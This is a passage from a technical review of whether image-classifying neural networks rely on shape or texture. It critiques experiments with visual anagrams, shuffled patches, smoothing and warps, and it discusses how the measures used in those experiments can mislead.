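Three methods that raise shape bias had little or no effect on CSS: training on stylised images, adversarial training, and top-k sparsity, which keeps only the strongest activations in each layer. Stronger attacks during adversarial training raised shape bias further but did not improve CSS. A network can therefore follow shape in most cue-conflict images without becoming much better at using the arrangement of parts. It may have learned to recognise an eye or a beak in any texture. Wen and colleagues saw signs of this when they mapped the pixels that most affected a network trained with stylised images. In several examples, those pixels were concentrated on a single eye.

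(Li and colleagues found that a form of top-k sparsity partly restored performance on their odd-one-out test after classification training. It had no such effect on CSS in the AlexNet and VGG-16 versions tested with anagrams. The networks differ, but this is another reason to doubt that the two tests measure the same thing.)

Across all 86 networks, shape bias and CSS have a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. The shape bias in this comparison isn't the usual ratio. With S and T as fractions of all images, it is

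√(S / (S + T)) × √S

The second factor lowers the score of networks that recognise few shapes. This reduces the problem with the rotation-trained ResNet-50 but doesn't remove it. Under the corrected formula, that network still scores higher than the supervised one (21.4% against 17.2%) because it is worse at recognising textures.

Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024) had found much the same with a different measure in *Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks*. They compared a network's activations for a photograph with those for altered versions of it. Their index is the network's tolerance to moving, turning and resizing the photograph, minus its tolerance to shuffling pieces of it. Training ResNet-50 on stylised images raised its shape bias from 0.214 to 0.814 but its index only from 0.2419 to 0.2497. In sparse networks, shape bias rose by 0.468 while the index fell by 0.05.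 The index has a weakness that anagrams don't. A network scores lower if its activations change when the photograph is rotated, but it can represent how an animal's parts fit together without treating an upside-down animal the same way.

*Visual Anagrams* tested 86 networks on cue-conflict images after removing the conflicting texture from the background and leaving it only inside the object. Shape bias rose substantially across the networks, and the gain for ordinary networks was about as large as the gain that stylised training produces on the original images. The networks themselves hadn't changed, so the higher scores can't reflect better representations of shape. However, a plain background makes the outline easier to see, so it's reasonable for a network to name the shape more often.

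CSS also predicted other abilities better than shape bias did. Its correlation with robustness to noise was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias. For the tendency to classify by the foreground object rather than the background, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.32. But strong networks tend to do well on many tests, so these correlations don't show that using the arrangement of parts makes a network more robust.

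### How networks come to use arrangement

The researchers attribute high scores mainly to training that links parts of an image to the whole. In DINOv2, for example, one network sees small crops of an image and learns to match the output of another that sees larger crops. Captions may have a similar effect, since one caption describes an entire picture. The researchers think that learning to fill in hidden patches is not enough by itself, although the masked autoencoder, which is trained this way, did best on Wen and colleagues' test.

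The way a transformer encodes position also seems to matter a great deal. The standard ViT-B/16 encodes each patch's absolute position. The researchers compared it with supervised versions that encode the offset between patches, including rotary encodings, which do this by rotating the lists of numbers that attention compares:

| Position encoding in supervised ViT-B/16 | CSS |
|---|---|
| Absolute | 23.61% |
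| Relative | 38.89% |
| Rotary | 51.38% |
| Rotary and absolute | 51.38% |
| Mixed rotary | 48.61% |
| Mixed rotary and absolute | 52.77% |

If the networks were otherwise trained alike, the encoding alone more than doubles the score. The plain rotary version gets 37 pairs right, only seven fewer than DINOv2-B/14. Some supervised transformers therefore do fairly well, which makes it hard to accept the later summary in *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) that they fail at configural processing. It also means the training objective can't be the whole explanation.

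To find out which layers of DINOv2-B/14 combine information from distant parts of an image, the researchers restricted attention in one block of layers at a time. The network divides an image into 256 patches, each 14 pixels wide. In one condition, each patch could draw only on patches within one or two steps of it, counting horizontally and vertically, and in the other, only on patches farther away. The class token, from which the network computes its answer, could draw on everything in both conditions.

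Restricting patches to their neighbours substantially reduced CSS, especially in the middle blocks. Excluding the neighbours made little or no difference. The restriction had a weaker effect in the supervised ViT-B/16. The researchers conclude that early layers process patches fairly locally and that middle layers reinterpret them using the rest of the image. When they applied the restriction to many blocks at once in four sizes of DINOv2, the middle blocks again mattered most.

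However, the two restrictions differ greatly in size. A patch and its neighbours within two steps make up at most 13 of the 256 patches. Limiting a patch to this neighbourhood removes about 95% of the patches it can draw on, while blocking the neighbourhood removes about 5%. Comparing 13 neighbouring patches with 13 distant ones would have been fairer. Two steps are also only 28 pixels, less than half the width of an anagram square. The experiment shows that DINOv2 needs information from beyond a patch's immediate surroundings, but some of it could come from the same square.

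Comparing activations provides separate evidence, and the method also works for convolutional networks. The researchers measured similarity for 60 pairs of each of three kinds: the same squares forming different animals, different squares forming the same animal, and different squares forming different animals. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP G/14, a caption-trained transformer with a CSS of 77.78%, images with the same squares were the most similar. By the last layers, sharing squares no longer made images more similar, and only sharing an animal did. In ResNet-50, sharing squares had a stronger effect on similarity than sharing an animal in all layers. This result is consistent with the network's low score, although the feature with the strongest effect on activations does not necessarily determine the label.

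*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) offers an explanation for DINOv2's advantage. It splits the activation of the patch at position p in image x into three parts:

activation(p, x) = overall average + effect of position p + remainder for image x

The effect of position p is the average activation at p across many images, minus the overall average. The remainder depends on the particular image, and the study calls it content. In DINOv2, the position part preserves the two-dimensional layout of the patches through the middle layers, while the content part gains information from other patches. In a supervised ViT-B/16, the layout shrinks almost to a single dimension by the middle of the network, which would make it hard to work out how parts fit together. But the study compares only two networks, and they differ in many ways besides how they preserve position.

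Wen and colleagues also found that a patch's location becomes hard to read from the deeper layers of a supervised transformer but stays easy to read in a masked autoencoder. Masked autoencoders are trained to fill in hidden patches, so if that training isn't enough for configural processing, preserving position isn't enough either.

### Seams, unfamiliar images and the choice of animals

Rearranging the squares creates new edges and contours at the seams between them. A network might identify the elephant from a few of these without using the overall arrangement. The researchers' main evidence against this is that all three BagNets scored close to chance, even though their small receptive fields can straddle a seam.

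This control rules out only seam features that fit into 33 pixels. A larger network could use a feature 80 pixels wide that spans one seam. BagNets also do very badly on images with unfamiliar textures, so they may have failed partly because the anagrams are paintings. Current transformers can detect whether a contour continues from one patch to the next. *I Walk the Line* (2026) rotated individual patches to break their contours' alignment with neighbouring patches, and found attention heads that responded to the difference. Such a head could provide useful evidence at the seams of an anagram.

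Still, it's hard to see how SigLIP could get 56 pairs right from isolated seams alone. In a ViT-B/16, the edges of the anagram squares coincide with the edges of the network's own patches, so no patch contains a seam, and the network has to relate at least two patches to detect one. If it then follows a contour from square to square until it has most of an elephant's outline, it is using the arrangement, even though it gets that information at the seams.

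The two images in a pair also differ slightly in content by the time they reach most of the networks, because cropping them from 256 to 224 pixels removes 16 pixels from each side, or about 23% of the area. A strip cropped from a square at the edge of one image may remain in the other, where the same square is in the middle. The BagNets presumably received the same crops and still did badly, so the missing strips probably help little. The paper also mentions rotating the pieces, which would change the direction of the edges inside a square, but its formal definition only reorders them.

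Unfamiliar images are a more serious problem for interpreting low scores. A network has to recognise both animals, so an ordinary recognition error on either one lowers its score. If it used arrangement perfectly but named each black painting correctly only 49% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would score 0.49², or about 24%, which is the supervised ViT-B/16's score. By the same calculation, SigLIP's 77.78% would require 88% accuracy on single images. SigLIP learned from captioned pictures, which may well have included more paintings than ImageNet does.

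The researchers reply that even low-scoring networks can classify single anagram images successfully. But a network that ignores arrangement could do that too, by getting one image right in each pair. Counting how often a network gives both images the same label would be more informative. Frequent matches would suggest that the squares determine its answer, while two different wrong labels would suggest that it has trouble recognising the pictures. High scores are easier to interpret, since unfamiliar images make success harder.

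With only 72 pairs, a score near 50% has a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points. The researchers therefore made a larger set of 1,440 pairs and tested all 86 networks again. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.99, so chance in the choice of pairs doesn't explain the large differences between networks. But the same kind of generator made both sets, and it can produce only arrangements it can paint as two recognisable animals. The results might differ for photographs, or for manufactured objects, which often have a distinctive part that identifies them.

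A network can also score highly without using the animal's complete outline. A square 64 pixels wide can contain an ear or an eye, and the position of an ear relative to an eye in the next square might be enough to distinguish a wolf from an elephant. Anagrams that moved groups of neighbouring squares as blocks would show whether the best networks also use spatial relations across the whole animal.

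## Measuring reliance by removing shape or texture

A network that recognises both animals in an anagram can use the arrangement of parts, but it may not need that arrangement to classify an ordinary photograph. Its reliance on a cue is the accuracy it loses when that cue is removed. When cues conflict, one may determine the network's answer because it's salient or covers more of the image, but the network may not need that cue when the others are intact.

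*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) bases a test on this distinction. It suppresses shape, texture or colour one at a time and concludes that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape.

### Objections to the cue-conflict test

Like Kim and colleagues, Burgert and colleagues object that the textures in cue-conflict images contain pieces of contour. They add that these textures also carry colour, and that colour cannot count as a separate cue when the only options are shape and texture.

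They also object that the texture covers the background, so a network that averages evidence over the whole image gets more evidence for the texture's class. Two earlier experiments support this. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, a supervised ResNet-50 became slightly shape-biased only once the background texture was completely removed. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022), a ResNet-50's texture preference rose linearly with the strength of the background texture.

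Their last objection is that the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure. Burgert and colleagues used written names in their own study, but they didn't repeat the cue-conflict test using names, so the size of this effect is unknown. The icons couldn't have changed the networks' scores.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

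To disrupt shape, Burgert and colleagues cut each photograph into a grid of squares and shuffled them. They intended a 3 × 3 grid, with squares about 75 pixels wide, to disrupt global shape and a 6 × 6 grid, with squares about 37 pixels wide, to disrupt local shape. To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, giving more weight to those of similar colour. This smooths fur but mostly preserves strong edges. To remove colour, they converted the photographs to greyscale.

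They checked the transformations with two measures of texture (variation in brightness within small windows, and the share of fine detail in the image) and two of shape (how well edges and brightness gradients match the original). A score of 1 means no loss:

| Transformation | Texture score | Shape score |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Squares shuffled, 6 × 6 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
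| Squares rotated in place, 6 × 6 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

These scores can be misleading. Each texture measure is the altered image's value divided by the original's, capped at 1. Shuffling creates sharp edges where the squares meet, and the cap hides any fine detail these edges add. The shape measures compare the two images position by position, so they count a contour as damaged even if it has only moved. When Jiang and colleagues shifted a photograph sideways by five pixels, the shape scores fell substantially, although the object was still fully recognisable.

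The main study used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 everyday categories. Twenty people saw each photograph once, in one of five versions (the original or one of the four alterations). The procedure was much like that of the cue-conflict experiment, but participants chose one of 16 written names or "not clear". A network's answer counted as correct only if it gave the right category more than half of the total probability. The table shows the percentage of their original accuracy that people and networks kept:

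| | Shuffled 3 × 3 | Shuffled 6 × 6 | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

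(ConvNeXtV2 and EfficientNet are newer convolutional networks. The last two rows are vision transformers, and CLIP learned from images with captions.)

For the standard ResNet-50, smoothing the texture reduced accuracy slightly more than the 3 × 3 shuffle. The evidence that the network relies more on shape than on texture therefore comes from the 6 × 6 shuffle, after which it kept only 28% of its accuracy. The same architecture kept 62% after modern training, with more epochs and much heavier augmentation, so the weakness isn't inherent to the architecture. But modern augmentation often includes pasting a rectangle from one photograph into another, which may have made these networks less sensitive to the artificial edges that shuffling creates. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that similarities between augmentation and their transformations may have affected the results.

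The results also depend on the scoring rule. If the most probable category counts as the answer, even when its probability is below 50%, the standard ResNet-50 gets 36% after the 6 × 6 shuffle and ConvNeXtV2 gets 75%, about the same as people.

The features a network relies on depend heavily on what it has to classify. Burgert and colleagues also fixed the architecture, a ResNet-50, and compared photographs of everyday things with medical and satellite images. Removing colour substantially reduced performance on most of the medical datasets, probably because colour helps to diagnose skin and tissue samples. On satellite images, smoothing the texture reduced performance much more than it did on everyday photographs, and the shuffle reduced it less. Many of the satellite classes, such as fields and residential areas, are defined by repeating patterns.

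### What the 6 × 6 shuffle removes

"Local shape" is a misleading name for what the 6 × 6 shuffle removes. Each square is 37 pixels wide and can hold an eye, a corner or a short curve, so many local contour features survive. The shuffle destroys the global shape and any parts wider than a square, such as a head or a wheel. It also disrupts large-scale texture. The patches on a giraffe can be wider than 37 pixels, and so can the bottles in a wall of bottles, which counts as a texture under Geirhos and colleagues' definition.

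The shuffle also adds false edges. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues copied a strip two pixels wide along every seam of a shuffled photograph and laid these strips over the unshuffled original. The object stayed in one piece under a grid of lines. They did this for three grid sizes, though not for 6 × 6:

| Grid | ResNet-50, lines only | ResNet-50, shuffled | ConvNeXtV2, lines only | ConvNeXtV2, shuffled |
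|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 95.0% | 92.1% | 99.1% | 98.3% |
| 4 × 4 | 80.9% | 54.8% | 95.7% | 85.9% |
| 8 × 8 | 54.0% | 6.9% | 91.1% | 34.7% |

Burgert and colleagues correctly conclude that false edges alone don't explain the results. But the lines in the 8 × 8 grid, which cover only about 12% of the image, lower the standard ResNet-50's accuracy about half as much as the full shuffle does. The seams may therefore explain much of its poor performance on shuffled photographs. The lines barely affect ConvNeXtV2, yet it still does badly on the 8 × 8 shuffle. It is therefore better evidence that a convolutional network needs structure wider than a small square, even though its accuracy falls less.

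### Why shuffled patches fail when patches are enough

BagNet-33 classifies most ImageNet photographs correctly from unordered windows 33 pixels wide. The standard ResNet-50 loses nearly three quarters of its accuracy on the 6 × 6 shuffle, even though the shuffled squares are slightly wider than those windows.

Part of the explanation is that BagNet's windows overlap. A window 33 pixels wide fits inside a square 37 pixels wide in only 5 × 5 = 25 positions. The 36 squares therefore allow 900 positions, out of 192 × 192 = 36,864 in the whole image, so only about one window in 40 avoids a seam. This makes shuffling the photograph quite different from shuffling BagNet's features, and even BagNet-33 might do badly on these images. Burgert and colleagues didn't test it, though doing so would have shown how much the seams can hurt a network that doesn't use arrangement.

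Brendel and Bethge pointed out in 2019 that overlapping receptive fields make it hard to scramble an image without changing its local features, so they used texture synthesis, which doesn't cut the image into squares. VGG-16 lost far less accuracy on their images than the standard ResNet-50 did on the 6 × 6 shuffle. The two results aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that the scrambling method greatly affects how much accuracy a model loses.

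The other part of the explanation is that a network may use large features even when small ones would be enough. Suppose one network adds 2 to its score for "knife" if it finds a sharp tip anywhere in the image, and another 2 if it finds a short straight edge anywhere. A second network adds 4 only if it finds a sharp tip that runs into 60 pixels of straight edge. Both give every ordinary knife a score of 4. After the 6 × 6 shuffle, the first network can still give a score of 4, but the second gives 0.

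A ResNet-50, unlike BagNet-33, can learn such large features, and its training doesn't reward it for correctly classifying photographs cut into pieces. The 28% is therefore compatible with BagNet's success. It is also some evidence against the view that a ResNet-50 only counts small features, though the evidence would be much stronger if there were no seams between the pieces.

The results for different grids suggest how large the useful parts are. The standard ResNet-50 does fairly well with squares 75 pixels wide, but loses nearly half its accuracy at 56 pixels and most of it at 37. This roughly agrees with Farahat and colleagues, who scrambled features inside networks and concluded that convolutional networks combine features into parts of intermediate size.

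### Does smoothing remove enough texture?

Comparing the 80% for texture with the 28% for local shape makes sense only if the two transformations do similar amounts of damage. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the bilateral filter leaves about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle leaves less than a fifth of the shape. The two scales aren't equivalent, but these measurements provide no evidence that the damage was similar.

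The filter also preserves strong edges whether they belong to an outline or a pattern, so a zebra's stripes may survive while fine fur disappears. Burgert and colleagues concede that smoothing can leave visible texture, and Kim and colleagues object that the method doesn't fully account for low-level texture. Stronger smoothing would remove more texture, but it would also blur the contours.

Their experiment with two transformations at once has the same problem. Networks did best when only shape was left, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour. But the "only shape" images were smoothed greyscale photographs, which presumably still had a good deal of texture.

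The choice of photographs probably makes reliance look smaller than it is. Burgert and colleagues selected the images that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently, adding some by hand for categories with too few. A classifier is likely to be confident when several cues agree, and removing one cue then does little harm. For example, the toy classifier that decides by s + t needed shape only for the tenth of its photographs that had no usable texture. It was also least confident about those, so an experimenter who kept only the photographs it classified confidently would have found no reliance on shape.

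Burgert and colleagues' results for all 1,000 ImageNet classes are a partial check on the main study. On average, a ResNet-50 kept 62% of its accuracy per class after smoothing, compared with 80% in the main study, and 24% after the 6 × 6 shuffle, compared with 28%. Texture apparently matters more when a network has to distinguish dog breeds than when it only has to recognize a dog. The Chesapeake Bay retriever was among the classes most dependent on texture. But 88% of the classes still lost more accuracy from the shuffle than from smoothing. The exceptions included zebra, corn and stone wall, which look much the same in pieces. The main study's photographs and 16 broad categories therefore affect the size of the losses, but they don't explain why the shuffle does more harm than smoothing.

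### Matching the damage

Jiang and colleagues replied in July 2026 with an attempt to equalise the doses. They replaced the shuffle with a warp, which moves the points of a grid and stretches the image smoothly between them, so there are no seams. For texture they used Gaussian blur. They then estimated how much information about the categories each version of the photographs had lost:

1. Describe every photograph by the strength of its detail at several scales, in 21 overlapping regions and three colour channels. No neural network is involved.
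2. Using the unaltered photographs, find the combinations of these numbers that best separate the 16 categories.
3. For each set of photographs, divide the spread between the categories by the spread within them. Call this ratio J.

Their Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) is

SDI = 1 − J(altered) / J(unaltered)

For example, if blurring lowers J from 2 to 1.5, the SDI is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues varied the strength of the blur and the warp and compared the networks' accuracy at similar SDI values. All five convolutional networks, including a ResNet-50, lost more accuracy from the blur than from the warp, so by this test they rely more on texture than on shape.

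Jiang and colleagues also changed both of the main transformations, so the matching may not be what reversed the result. Before any matching, at one representative setting of each transformation, the ResNet-50 already kept less accuracy after the blur (64%) than after the warp (72%), and so did three of the other four networks. Blur also damages more than texture. At that setting, the brightness gradients of the blurred images had a correlation of only 0.57 with those of the originals, so a network that needed sharp contours would lose accuracy too.

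The SDI itself is open to doubt. Step 2 can use up to 512 numbers per photograph and has only 800 photographs, so the combinations it finds may partly fit accidents of those particular images. Almost any alteration would then lower J, even if it did no harm to the category. The description also records where in the image the detail is, so a warp may score as more damaging than it really is. In that case a warp and a blur with the same SDI wouldn't be equally destructive, and the comparison would exaggerate reliance on texture. (Jiang and colleagues report broadly similar trends with three other measures of separation, but the uneven treatment of warp and blur could affect those as well.)

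They acknowledge that their conclusion depends on the transformations, networks, photographs and features they chose. But they are right that a larger loss of accuracy can mean either that a network relies more on a cue or that the experimenter removed more of what distinguishes the categories.

### Facts and the word "bias"

Burgert and colleagues deny in their title that these networks are biased towards texture, but in their abstract they deny only that the bias is inherent. Geirhos and colleagues agree that it is not inherent. They wrote in 2018 that the bias is "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data", and they trained a ResNet-50 to prefer shape.

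Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, defends the stronger claim that texture bias comes from the architecture. Kayyam trained small networks to tell striped squares from dotted circles, so that shape and texture each predicted the class perfectly. The networks followed texture when the cues conflicted, and they did better with texture alone than with shape alone. They therefore both preferred texture and relied on it more, at least for these simple figures. But one of the networks was a multilayer perceptron, which has no convolution and no built-in bias toward nearby pixels. Its reliance on texture must have come from the training images, as Kayyam's description implies, and this weakens the case that convolution causes texture bias.

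If "bias" means the cue that wins a conflict, Burgert and colleagues' experiment can't refute texture bias, because none of their images contains conflicting cues. Their objections, especially the one about background texture, are good reasons to distrust the exact scores. But when a standard ResNet-50's answer on the original cue-conflict images matches either the shape or the texture, it usually matches the texture, and the model's behaviour on shuffled photographs doesn't change that.

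Geirhos and colleagues also concluded that machine recognition "overly relies on object textures rather than global object shapes", so there is more room for disagreement if "bias" means reliance. But Burgert and colleagues' figures don't contradict that conclusion. Their standard ResNet-50 lost 20% of its accuracy when they smoothed the texture and 17% when they disrupted global shape with the 3 × 3 shuffle.

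Much of the remaining dispute is over whether an eye, a wheel or a bottle among many bottles counts as shape or texture. Burgert and colleagues call these local shape, and suggest that networks that appeared to prefer texture in cue-conflict images may have been relying on local shape instead. Geirhos and colleagues allow a texture to contain small shapes. Both accounts are consistent with a network that relies mostly on pieces smaller than the object, and neither gives much support to the idea that a standard ResNet-50 depends on whole outlines.

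Burgert and colleagues found that ordinary photographs become harder to classify when they lose the structure of their parts than when they lose their surface detail. Jiang and colleagues found the opposite. Testing the same networks with the shuffle, the warp and both kinds of smoothing, with BagNets as a control for the seams, would show how much of this factual disagreement comes from the transformations.
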